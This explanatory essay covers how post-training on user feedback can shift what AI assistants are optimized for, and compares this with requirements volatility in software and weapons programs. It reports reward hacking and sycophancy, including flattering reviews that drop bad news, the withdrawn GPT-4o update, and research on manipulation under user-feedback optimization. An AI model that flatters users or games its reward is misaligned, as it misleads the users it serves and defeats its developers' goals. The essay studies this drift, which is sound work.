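# How continuous user feedback reshapes what an AI system is optimized to do

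## What is an AI system optimized to do, and where does user feedback enter?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on a large language model, a system that learns from a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. After this training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, in a second stage called post-training, to turn it into a product. Post-training continues after the product is released. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

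Part of the evidence behind such updates comes from users, who press thumbs up, pick one of two answers, complain, or come back the next day. Data like this is a user signal when a developer treats it as evidence of quality. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons companies want it: it costs nothing to collect, it tracks what the business cares about, and it could help fit answers to each user. But training on user signals can change what a system is in effect optimized to do, sometimes without anyone choosing the change.

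### Goal, specification, reward and behavior

A user pastes in a plan for a meal-kit company and asks an AI assistant for its opinion. Each box costs $14 to make and deliver but sells for $12. She intends to put her savings into the company.

The intended goal is what the developers, on reflection, want the system to do for its users and others. Here they presumably want her to learn that she would lose $2 on every box, and to get some idea of what might fix that. An intended goal exists in people's minds, and two colleagues may have different versions of it without noticing.

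A behavior specification is an attempt to write down the goal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document on how the company's models should behave, directs an assistant asked to critique someone's work to give constructive feedback and not act as "a sponge that doles out praise." This rules out simply praising the meal-kit plan, but leaves open how blunt the assistant should be with someone who has already quit her job. Anthropic publishes a comparable document for Claude, called a constitution.

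Training, however, requires a number, so it adjusts the system to raise a reward signal, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the goal. Suppose the reward signal is the predicted chance of a thumbs up. A candid review of the plan might score 0.4 and one that opens by admiring the concept 0.7, but neither score measures the effect on the savings.

The behavior the model learns, meaning what it does when the next plan arrives, can differ even from what the reward favored. If nearly every plan in training had a fatal flaw, the model may learn to find fatal flaws in sound plans too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists this kind of faulty generalization among four reasons why the company's models depart from its specification. The other three are that training lags behind the specification, which OpenAI usually writes for a point zero to three months ahead; that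 training can accidentally teach the wrong thing; and that it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. Anthropic likewise warns readers of its constitution to expect a gap between intention and reality. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of how well models adhere to such documents, supports the warning, reporting significant gaps despite developers' promises.

A published specification is weak evidence of what a system is optimized for. It affects optimization to the extent that developers build it into the reward or the training examples. Anthropic does this fairly directly by having Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, which become training data for later models.

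### How post-training works

Post-training usually starts with imitation. OpenAI describes training the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. With the meal-kit plan, the model might write four reviews, and whatever distinguishes the best-scoring one becomes slightly more common in everything it writes afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran about 10,000 such steps on Meta's general assistant, with 128 examples per step and four candidate answers to choose from.

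Nobody can grade that many answers by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. The standard method starts from pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the gap between two scores implies a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The scores therefore predict what people choose, and anything that influences those choices also affects the scores. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) filtered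 their comparisons for differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not treat either as a sign of quality.

A reward model can also learn directly from users. Han and colleagues trained one on a million responses to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one, so the team oversampled those messages until they made up a tenth of the training data.

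In practice the reward is rarely one score. OpenAI combines several, covering among other things whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the *Model Spec* and liked by users, and it acknowledges that their relative weights shape the resulting model. Suppose the candid review of the meal-kit plan scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for predicted user approval, while a flattering review scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on approval, the candid review wins, 0.58 to 0.51. If the weight on approval rises to 0.3 and the weight on helpfulness stays the same, the flattering review wins, 0.69 to 0.62. Han and colleagues tried these same weights, plus 0.3 for safety, but they applied each score to its own set of requests instead of adding the scores for each answer.

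Developers also put a brake on the process. Pushed hard enough, a model will find odd answers that score well for bad reasons, so training charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. What training maximizes is then, roughly,

average reward − β × average of log(p_new / p_ref)

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the brake. The second average is known as the KL divergence. If the model has become ten times likelier than the reference to give some answer, that answer costs it about 2.3β. The charge depends on distance alone: a move toward candor costs as much as an equal move toward flattery. It also matters whether the reference stays put. Han and colleagues measured distance from the model they began with. Nie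 and colleagues used a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. A reference that follows along behind limits how fast a model moves, and does much less to limit how far it ends up.

### What user signals measure

Users give some signals explicitly, when they mean to express an opinion, and others implicitly, while they are trying to get something done. Usage data records only that people used the system and for how long.

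| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down (explicit) | Approval of one answer, at the moment of reading | Everyone who pressed nothing; whether the answer was right |
| Choice between two answers (explicit) | Which one the user likes better | Whether both were poor, and why one won |
| Kept edit (implicit) | The user let a suggested change stand | Whether she checked it |
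| Complaint (implicit) | A failure bad enough to write about | Errors that please, or that nobody notices |
| Rephrased request (implicit) | The first answer probably missed the point | Users who simply thought of something better to ask |
| Return visit (usage) | The product seemed worth reopening | Which answer brought the user back; habit |
| Session length (usage) | Time and attention spent | Whether the time went on progress or on confusion |

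The Meta teams found many problems with the explicit signals, which look the most trustworthy. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Proper refusals of unsafe requests tended not to receive them. Nie and colleagues found a related pattern in thumbs up, which users gave to the concrete answer at the end and not to the assistant's early clarifying questions. A good reviewer of the meal-kit plan might well begin by asking what delivery costs, and users would tend not to reward that question. The same team's models for predicting thumbs also partly reflected the type of conversation, since some types attract far more approval than others, and how pleased the user seemed before the answer arrived.

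For these reasons, Nie and colleagues judged models of user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The models were too vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without serving the goal. The team kept two of the signals it had explored, thumbs up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, and used them only to help rank candidate answers for inclusion in the training data.

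Better measurement would not fix every problem with user feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that people like validation, that they rate an answer before they see its consequences, and that they often cannot see what the system did on their behalf. A few may also rate dishonestly to steer the system. Our would-be founder rates the review within minutes. If the business fails a year later, the answer that encouraged it does not receive a thumbs down.

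Return visits are a closer measure of lasting value, but they are hard to attribute to any one answer. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The team controlled for how heavily people used the product that first day, but this is still a correlation, since people who like an assistant may both give hearts and come back.

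How to read usage data depends on the goal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents return visits as a sign of usefulness but rejects time spent as a measure of success, arguing that less time in the product often means it worked. Nie and colleagues openly aim to raise engagement, both in breadth (how regularly people engage at all) and in depth (how much they engage once they do). If a founder learns about her $2 loss in three minutes and closes the app, her visit is a success by OpenAI's stated standard but a poor result by a measure of depth.

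### Training and release

User signals affect a system at two points. During training, they can form part of the reward or help developers choose the examples the model learns from. After training, they help developers decide which candidate model to release to the public.

At the second point, companies usually run A/B tests, giving a new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their behavior with that of the rest. OpenAI runs small A/B tests on promising candidates and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, alongside automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on testing by staff. At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically assigned 10% of traffic to each test group and measured results over one week. They also A/B tested changes to the training recipe, and switched to a different reinforcement learning method after it produced a 1.52%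 gain in breadth.

Choosing which model to release based on user feedback is also a form of optimization, though a slower one. A company could keep all user signals out of its reward and still end up with an assistant selected for being liked, if each month it released the candidate users liked best. Using the same signal for both training and release decisions also removes a safeguard. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting score, averaged over a fixed set of requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten model versions. They proposed using the score to block releases that would lower that rate, and they also trained on it. A release test built on the training score will pass whatever that score wrongly rewards, so their advice to pair it with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety is important. They wrote that the score alone would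 mainly capture positive tone.

### Correction, deliberate change and drift

Say that over six months the assistant's reviews of business plans grow gentler. At least three histories could lie behind this.

In one case, the developers always wanted constructive reviews, and they learned from complaints that the old version sneered at beginners. After they retrained it, the founder is still told about her $2 loss, but more politely. This is a correction because the goal stayed the same and the behavior moved closer to it.

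In another case, the developers come to think that the assistant should hold back its overall verdict until the user asks for one. They debate the change, agree on it, and amend the specification, so the change of goal is deliberate. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) is a real example, publicly announcing new principles for users aged 13 to 17 on a stated date. User feedback can properly prompt this kind of change, since developers do learn from users that their original goal was wrong.

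In the last case, every update included a small reward for predicted thumbs up, and warm reviews got more of them. The $2 loss moved from the opening line to a remark near the end, and then disappeared from the review, without anyone discussing it in a meeting. This is objective drift, a change over successive updates in what a system is in effect optimized to do, which nobody decided to make. Somebody did decide to use thumbs up as a signal, but not to adopt everything that signal rewards. OpenAI also decided to use this signal before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users.

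The reviews might read much the same in all three histories for the first few months. Telling the histories apart requires a record of the original goal and of whether anyone with the authority to change it did so. Even a written specification can obscure the difference between deliberate change and drift if people edit it after the fact. When training teaches a model something at odds with the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's policy is to adjust either the behavior or the document until they match. Adjusting the document is a deliberate change if people have weighed the new behavior and want it, but if they edit the text because the model already behaves that way, they are only recording the drift. Software engineers have kept similar records for decades of the requirements that state what a system must do, and can use them to calculate how fast those requirements change, a rate they call requirements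 volatility.

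## How much do requirements change in large software programs, and at what cost?

Suppose a city transit agency orders a new ticketing system. Before anyone writes code, the agency and its supplier agree on 400 requirements, such as gates that open within half a second of a valid tap and machines that sell monthly passes. When passengers start using the system three years later, it will do things that weren't on the original list, and some of the 400 requirements will have been dropped. Software engineers' figures for this kind of change show how far a project's goals can move even when people write them down, debate them and sign them.

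### Counting changes

The signed list is a baseline, an agreed version against which the agency and its supplier record later changes. Each item on it is a requirement, which *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) defines as a documented, externally observable characteristic of the desired system. The paper distinguishes requirements from needs, which are the things users, customers or the market actually need, written down or not.

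Engineers calculate requirements volatility as follows:

volatility = (requirements added + deleted + modified in a period) / number of requirements

If the agency adds six requirements in March, rewords eight and drops two, the volatility for the month is 16/400, or 4%, but the list grows only from 400 to 404. Growth in the number or scope of requirements is called requirements creep. A project that keeps swapping old features for new ones can be very volatile with no creep. Some teams, particularly those that replan every few weeks, never settle on a baseline. For these teams, *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?* (Lane and Boehm, 2007) counts changes in what the system can do.

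A simple count treats all changes alike, so a new label on a button counts as much as a decision to accept bank cards at every gate. It also covers only deliberate changes that people write down, so it misses objective drift. If an AI assistant becomes more flattering over six updates while its published specification stays the same, its requirements volatility by this measure is zero.

### How fast requirements grow

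Because requirements differ so much in size, analysts often measure a system's growth in function points instead of counting requirements. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced the method in 1979. The analyst lists five kinds of item in the requirements: data that users enter, reports and other results, simple look-ups, data stores that the system keeps, and data stores that it reads from other systems. The analyst then assigns each item points according to its kind and complexity. In the standard scheme, an average input, such as the form for registering a travel card, gets 4 points. A complex output, such as the monthly revenue report, gets 7, and an average internal store, such as the file of cardholders' accounts, gets 10. Together, these three items total 21 function points. The total doesn't depend on the programming language and can be calculated before any code exists, so counting at the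 baseline and again at delivery gives a fairly direct measure of growth.

The best-known rate comes from Capers Jones, a consultant who had studied thousands of software projects. In a 1996 magazine column on why such projects fail, he put the average rate of change in requirements at about 1% per calendar month. That sounds slow, but it compounds. A system of 10,000 function points that grows by 1% a month for 36 months reaches

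10,000 × 1.01^36 ≈ 14,300 function points

About 4,300 of those points, or 30% of the delivered system, were not in the original requirements. Jones similarly writes that almost a third of the features in a 36-month project may be afterthoughts, compared with a little over 10% in a 12-month project. In the worst case he describes, a three-year project delivered a product that exceeded the functions in its initial requirements by about 289%, which is compound growth of about 3.8% a month.

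Jones describes his monthly 1% as a rate of change but then compounds it as a rate of growth. If some of those changes are rewordings or deletions, the delivered system contains fewer late additions than the compounding suggests. He also gives no sample or method for the average in the column. His company developed project-management tools, and the column recommends using such tools, but that gave him little reason to invent a figure as modest as 1%.

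A survey by Ferreira and colleagues points to growth of a similar size. Lane and Boehm report that the survey covered 232 projects and supplied data for a simulation of how requirements volatility affects cost, schedule and quality. More than 78% of respondents had experienced some volatility, and it had increased the size of the software by 32% on average. At Jones's average rate, growth of 32% takes about 28 months, so the two results are at least compatible for projects that last two or three years. However, respondents reported on their own projects and may not all have counted growth in the same way.

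Davis and colleagues collect other estimates that 20% to 53% of the original requirements change by the time a project ends. They also cite Yourdon and Young, two writers on software management, who reported that projects ran late or over budget whenever changes exceeded 0.5% to 1% a month. Jones's average is at the top of that range. If both figures are right, the average project runs late or over budget, which may be true but makes the threshold less useful as a warning sign. Nearly all of these numbers date from the 1990s and early 2000s, so they are better evidence about projects with long plans and one big delivery than about software updated every week.

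### Who asks for changes, and why

Some changes begin outside the project. A new law might give free travel to children under 16, a rival bus company might start taking payment by phone, or the firm that makes the gate software might release a version that no longer works with the agency's card readers. Lane and Boehm's list of causes includes legislation, market trends, new technology, and upgrades to components the project buys.

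Often, though, the need was there all along and people were slow to see it. Davis and colleagues name four events that lead to changes after everyone has agreed on the requirements: stakeholders review the document, they try a prototype, they use the current version, or the situation around the system changes. Only the last necessarily involves a new need. Passengers with suitcases always needed a wider gate, but the agency discovers this when it watches them struggle through a trial gate. Davis and colleagues consider it folly to limit such discoveries by showing people less.

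Requirements also change because stakeholders disagree. The agency's finance department wants a record of every trip, but its privacy officer wants no record that identifies a passenger. If both sign a requirement to keep "appropriate travel data," the argument resumes when a programmer has to decide what to store. Missing requirements cause changes too. If nobody wrote down what the gates should do when the network fails, somebody will have to add it later, and the addition will look like creep even though the need existed from the first day.

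Engineers and managers ask for changes as well. Engineers eventually split a requirement that gates open within half a second into separate limits on the card reader, the network and the database, and they may find these limits impossible to meet at the agreed price. Managers also drop or postpone requirements to save money or time. Lane and Boehm list this among the ordinary reasons for change, and it makes it harder to tell whether changes cause overruns or result from them.

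Researchers can study how common each of these causes is by examining change requests, the forms on which people propose a change for someone else to approve or refuse. Nurmuliani (2007), in *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*, did this for two releases of a product at one company. She tracked how quickly requests arrived, sorted them by type, origin and reason, and compared the types and reasons with the estimated effort. To check her categories, she asked people at the company to sort cards with change requests written on them into groups. Davis and colleagues report that 60% of the participants sorted by reason, and that their reasons included a new product strategy, a changed environment, a missing or unclear requirement, a better design, and a cut in scope. Because the requests were made at the time, this method does not rely on memory. However,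 two releases at one company cannot establish how common each reason is elsewhere, and a form records the reason that someone chose to give.

Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002), in *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, surveyed Australian companies to find working practices associated with stable requirements. Volatility was lower where developers and users communicated often, where the team inspected its requirements for errors, and where it used a definite method of analysis. About 38% of respondents had used no such method. Projects with more user representatives had higher volatility. This is weaker evidence against involving many users than it would otherwise be, because it is partly a result of how the researchers measured volatility. Their score included how hard it was for stakeholders to agree and how much effort went into accommodating different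 users, and both are likely to rise with the number of representatives.

### Why late changes cost more

Adding free travel for children in the second month of the ticketing project takes a new sentence in a document and perhaps an afternoon's discussion. Adding it in the thirtieth month affects the fare calculation, the card database, the ticket machine screens, the revenue report and the staff manual. Programmers have to find and change finished code in each place, and testers have to repeat old tests because a change to the fare calculation could break the sale of monthly passes. If a separate supplier makes the gates, someone may have to renegotiate its contract.

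Lane and Boehm estimate that a late change can take more than 100 times the nominal effort when the team must repeat comprehensive tests to verify it. This is the extreme case, and it involves changes of fairly local scope, where the alteration itself may be tiny compared with the testing. In the simulation by Ferreira and colleagues, each change also does progressively more damage once design has begun.

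Much of the cost is indirect. Hurried changes introduce errors, approvals take time, and people who have to redo finished work become frustrated and less productive. Managers who respond by adding staff can make a late project later, because existing staff must stop to train newcomers. Lane and Boehm also draw on research into "fire fighting," in which teams work overtime to absorb late changes, make mistakes because they are tired, and then must fix them under the same pressure.

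COCOMO II, a widely used model for estimating the effort that a software project will take, makes an explicit allowance for volatility. Boehm led its development. The model starts from the size of the software and adjusts it:

size used in the estimate = (1 + REVL/100) × size of the delivered software

REVL is the code that the team discards because requirements changed, as a percentage of the code it delivers. If the ticketing team delivers 100,000 lines and throws away another 20,000, REVL is 20 and COCOMO II estimates effort as though the system had 120,000 lines. Effort rises slightly faster than size in the model, so for a typical project the discarded code adds about 22% to the work. A change adds nothing to REVL if it arrives before anyone has written the relevant code, but if it arrives a year later, the team may have to discard thousands of lines. REVL excludes new features that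 survive to delivery because the delivered size already includes them.

The same number of changes can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Lane and Boehm say that continual change at a high rate probably stops all forward progress, and that a few controlled bursts may stop it for a while. Deferring changes to a later release probably does not, which is why some managers hold requirements fixed within each release. Zowghi and Nurmuliani consider changes made before the parties sign the specification to be constructive. Their respondents reported the most change at that early stage and less as projects went on, with a slight rise during coding and in-house testing.

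### Do changing requirements cause overruns?

It seems obvious that late changes to requirements affect a project, but the effect is harder to measure. Zowghi and Nurmuliani mailed a questionnaire to senior executives at 430 Australian software companies, asking about a project from the last two years. They received 92 replies, but 40 came from organizations that did not develop software in-house. The remaining 52 projects ranged from one to 3,000 person-months of work. Respondents answered from memory, rating their agreement with statements such as "requirements fluctuated in the later stages" on a five-point scale. The researchers combined these ratings into a volatility score.

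Projects with higher volatility scores were less likely to finish on time (correlation −0.41) or on budget (−0.31). In the researchers' statistical model, raising the volatility score by one point would reduce an even chance of finishing on time to about 27%, and an even chance of finishing on budget to about 34%. The researchers tested whether project size or organization size could explain the pattern and found no significant evidence that either did.

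These correlations are consistent with several explanations. Changes may have delayed the projects, but a delay also leaves more time for changes. At Jones's average rate, a project that runs a year late for some unrelated reason will gain nearly 13% in requirements during that year. Poor initial analysis could produce both vague requirements and an unrealistic schedule. Executives recalling an overrun may well remember the customer's changes more vividly than their own optimistic estimates. Zowghi and Nurmuliani left causal relationships to later interviews and field studies. Their earlier work had found no strong evidence that volatility directly affects productivity, which they took to include code quality and management quality.

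In March 2008, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published an assessment of major Department of Defense weapon programs. Of the 46 programs it surveyed about requirements, 63% had changed them since system development began. Development costs had risen 72% over the first estimates in programs that had changed requirements, and 11% in those that had not.

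The gap is less reliable than it looks. GAO excluded the C-130J transport aircraft from the 72% average because its cost growth was so extreme. Including it raises the average to 210%. If this is a simple average over the 29 or so programs with changes, the C-130J's development costs must have grown by about 4,000%. Because one program can nearly triple the average, it is a poor guide to what a typical program should expect. GAO also counted reductions and deferments of requirements as changes, along with additions. A program that is badly over budget has good reason to cut features, so some of the 63% may have changed their requirements because their costs had risen.

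Weapon programs also include hulls, engines and factories, and an error in any of these can cost more than rewriting software. Software was part of the trouble, since about half the programs that supplied data expected at least a quarter more lines of code than they did when development began. GAO does not report the cost of that growth separately.

The same set of programs is also open to a rival explanation, that many began development too early. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2008), a GAO director's testimony to Congress that April, reported that development costs grew 44% more in programs that started with immature technologies than in those that started with mature ones. Only 12% of programs had begun with all their critical technologies fully mature. 10% had completed a preliminary design review before committing to development, and the rest reached or expected to reach that review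 about two and a half years later on average. A program that rushes is likely to discover problems late and rewrite its requirements as a result. The changes would then still be expensive, but they would be a symptom of the rush.

GAO has weighted the two explanations differently over the years. In further testimony, *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2009) blamed both the lack of early systems engineering and the new requirements that the department allowed well into development. Systems engineering translates what a customer wants into specific features and checks that they can be built with the money, time and technology available. GAO later reported in *Weapon System Requirements* (2016) that growth in cost and schedule often had more to do with missing systems engineering than with requirements creep.

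In practice, it can be difficult to tell whether requirements changed because the customer wanted something new or because engineers were working out the details of the original request. GAO's *Defense Acquisition Process* (2015) reports that most of the current and former military service chiefs GAO interviewed were dissatisfied with how programs turned out, and thought the department should better integrate the setting of requirements with the buying of weapons. According to Government Executive (2015), GAO traced the problem to the point where engineers translate a broad requirement, such as an aircraft's range, into specifics like the size of its fuel tank. If the tank turns out to be too big for the wing, the team will have to add and alter lower-level requirements even though the customer has not asked for anything new, and a count of changes will include these as volatility.

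For its 2016 report, GAO compared nine programs in detail. The Small Diameter Bomb Increment I, a guided bomb, met its cost and schedule estimates after early systems engineering. The F-35 fighter began with little systems engineering and had serious problems. But the bomb also had mature technology and a design adapted from earlier work, while the F-35 had immature technology and a very complex design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early systems engineering. GAO cautions that its findings from the nine programs do not generalize.

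To separate these causes, a researcher would ideally assign similar projects at random to accept or refuse late changes and compare the results, but nobody is likely to do this with large programs such as fighter jets. It is very plausible that late changes add to costs, because the mechanism is clear and the correlations are in the expected direction. But the evidence doesn't establish that changes explain most of the gap between 72% and 11%, or that a program would save money by refusing them.

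### What it costs to refuse

Davis and colleagues object that research on volatility has counted the cost of making changes and ignored the cost of not making them. They point out that the cost of development is easy to minimize by asking for less. The important cost is that of satisfying the need, which in their account depends on the cost of development, the mismatch between the requirements and the needs, and the mismatch between changes in the requirements and changes in the needs. Refusing a change lowers the cost of development but may increase both mismatches.

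| | The need changes | The need stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The requirements change** | The team pays for rework and the system stays useful | The team pays for rework and gains nothing |
| **The requirements stay the same** | The project may finish on time with the wrong system | The cheapest case |

In their survey, Zowghi and Nurmuliani asked whether projects finished on time and on budget, not whether the result met users' needs, and this choice of outcomes favors projects that refuse changes. An agency that refused the new children's fare could open its ticketing system on schedule, and the project would have counted as a success even if staff then had to let children through the gates by hand.

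Davis and colleagues conclude that requirements should change in proportion to needs. This is a persuasive correction to the usual advice, but they support it with argument rather than measurements. The curves they use to illustrate how damage grows as requirements and needs diverge have no scales. Testing the idea would require measuring changes in needs separately from changes in the requirements document, which is difficult because some needs are unknown to everyone involved. Their advice is also hard to follow during a project because stakeholders will describe their whims as needs.

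Recent U.S. weapons programs give the objection some weight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that a major program is expected to take more than 12 years to deliver its first capability, long enough for needs and technology to change. The most relevant case is a software-centered system for controlling GPS satellites, which the Space Force canceled in April 2026 after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. The Space Force had little confidence that the system would deliver enough in time to meet operational needs. GAO argues that a weapon can meet all its technical requirements and still not be useful if it has not kept pace with its users' needs.

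In his 2008 testimony, Sullivan listed "locking in requirements before programs are ever started" among the remedies. By June 2025, GAO was warning against locking programs into rigid requirements. In its 2026 report, GAO favors iterative development, in which a company first builds a product with the minimum features that customers would value and adds more in later versions. The leading companies it studied reassess the case for each product, including what users need, at least every six months.

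GAO's emphasis has changed less than it first appears. It still wants the groundwork done early. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that GAO's main recommendation that year was for programs to start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. GAO has changed its advice on how much a program should try to settle at once. Jones's rate of 1% a month helps explain the appeal of shorter cycles. At that rate, requirements grow by about 6% in six months and would more than quadruple over 12 years, although an average from ordinary software projects is not reliable over such a long period. A study of leading companies, however, cannot show how many others worked iteratively and failed.

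Repeated revision can also make people lose track of where they started. GAO found that 58% of the 43 weapon programs that supplied data in 2008 had reset their baseline at least once. The V-22 aircraft program had done so 10 times. A program measured only against its latest baseline can show little change each year and still end up far from the original plan. The same risk arises in AI training when the reference model is repeatedly updated.

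A program may have no final set of requirements to discover. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how IBM's OS/360 operating system grew from release to release, argued that a program in real use becomes part of the activity it serves. Once the new ticketing system offers cheap fares after nine o'clock, commuters start to travel later. The agency then has to run more trains at ten, and its managers want different fares and reports. The system has thus helped create the requirements for its next version. Lehman came to describe this as a feedback system, with many loops connecting users, managers, developers and the software. He concluded that developers must keep adapting software in use, or it will become steadily less satisfactory.

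Lehman's account helps explain why early analysis, however good, doesn't eliminate requirements volatility. It generalizes from the histories of particular systems and doesn't predict how fast any one program will change. In the feedback loops he studied, a developer had to read a request and write new code before the software behaved differently. Training on user signals can change an AI system's behavior without anyone reading a request.

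## How can feedback shift an objective that nobody decided to change?

A company that retrains an AI system on user signals can change what the system is optimized to do without deciding to. It might add several signals that together outweigh its main one, limit how far each update moves from the previous version rather than from the original, learn from an unrepresentative sample of reactions, or keep releasing whichever version people use most.

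The examples below are invented unless a source is named. Users' tastes stay fixed in all of them, so any drift comes from how the company uses their feedback.

### Dilution

When the reward is a weighted sum of several scores, the difference in reward between two answers to the same request is

difference = w₁ × (gap on score 1) + w₂ × (gap on score 2) + …

Suppose an assistant can write a candid or a flattering review of the meal-kit plan, and the company's primary score is 0.30 higher for the candid review. Three teams then develop new signals: predicted thumbs up, predicted return visits, and how well the answer matches the user's tone. After weighting, each signal is 0.12 higher for the flattering review.

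| New signals in the reward | Candid review's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One | 0.18 |
| Two | 0.06 |
| Three | −0.06 |

Each team tests its own signal and finds that the candid review still wins, as it would with any two of the signals combined. When the company adds all three, the flattering review wins, although no team set out to reward flattery. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in its April 2025 update, when changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have pushed the model into sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

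A test of the combined reward would reveal the reversal only if it measured candor. If the test measured user approval, the combined version would look like an improvement.

The weights can also be misleading, because a signal's influence depends on how widely its scores vary. If two typical answers differ by 0.6 in predicted thumbs up and by 0.1 on the primary score, thumbs up with a weight of 0.2 affects the difference in their total scores more than the primary score with a weight of 1.

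### A moving anchor

When training penalizes departure from a reference model with strength β, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

p_best(answer) is proportional to p_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Training starts from the probabilities the reference model gives to each answer and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses this to show that the model's distance from the reference, measured as KL divergence, cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β.

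Suppose 10% of the reference model's reviews are flattering, flattering reviews get 0.1 more reward than candid ones, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.1/0.5), or about 1.22, which raises the share of flattering reviews to about 12%. If the reward and the reference model stay the same, further training doesn't change that share.

If the company makes each round's model the reference for the next, the odds of flattery rise by another 22% with each round.

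| Rounds | Flattery, fixed reference | Flattery, moving reference | Moving case: distance from latest reference | Moving case: distance from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 12% | 23% | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 12% | 45% | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 12% | 86% | 0.003 | 1.58 |

The penalty applies only to the model's distance from the latest reference, which never exceeds about 0.005. After ten rounds, however, the model is about 200 times as far from the original as it was after one round.

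After k rounds with a penalty of β, the model is the same as if it had been trained for one round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds with a penalty of 0.5 therefore have the same effect as one round with a penalty of 0.05, which the team might well have rejected if anyone had proposed it. This assumes that every round finds the best trade-off, so training that stops short of it will drift more slowly.

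The same formula shows that dilution is more gradual than the table of leads suggests. If the reference model writes candid and flattering reviews equally often and β is again 0.5, 65% of reviews are candid with the primary score alone. Each new signal lowers that share by about six percentage points, to 59%, 53% and then 47%. A team could notice the first signal's effect by measuring how often the model was candid, but would see no change until the third if it only checked which answer scored higher.

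Developers have sound reasons to move the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of long training runs on reasoning tasks, the penalty increasingly dominated training and updates shrank. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot so the model could keep improving. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xiong, Shi and colleagues compared a fixed reference, which keeps the search near the original model, with one replaced every round, which amounts to maximizing reward with no limit on total distance from that model. Replacing the reference gave better results on math problems like those in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that resets led to models whose answers the reward model scored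 more accurately, and improved performance on a summarization task.

Other researchers are warier of updating the reference model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier, because refreshing the reference weakens the tie to the original model's abilities. In work on image generators, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) suggests that frequent updates make the model drift from the original faster, until the reference itself deteriorates and no longer restrains the model usefully.

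In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put a small language model through four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a larger reward model standing in for the humans. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. When each round instead continued from the previous one, the model moved further and further from the original. It deteriorated in the second round and never recovered, which they attribute partly to its answers becoming less varied under prolonged training.

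The quality of the reward helps reconcile these results. When a model is rewarded for correct answers in math, its developers want training to change it a lot. But if the reward overvalues flattery, letting the model change that much allows a small error in the reward to compound.

### Selective evidence

Most users never rate an answer. This would do little harm if the people who did were typical. Let *a* be the share of users who like an answer, *u* the chance that someone who likes it presses thumbs up, and *d* the chance that someone who dislikes it presses thumbs down. Then

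share of ratings that are thumbs up = a × u / (a × u + (1 − a) × d)

If *u* and *d* are equal, the result is *a*, however few people respond. If they differ, the result is biased, and collecting more ratings will not fix it.

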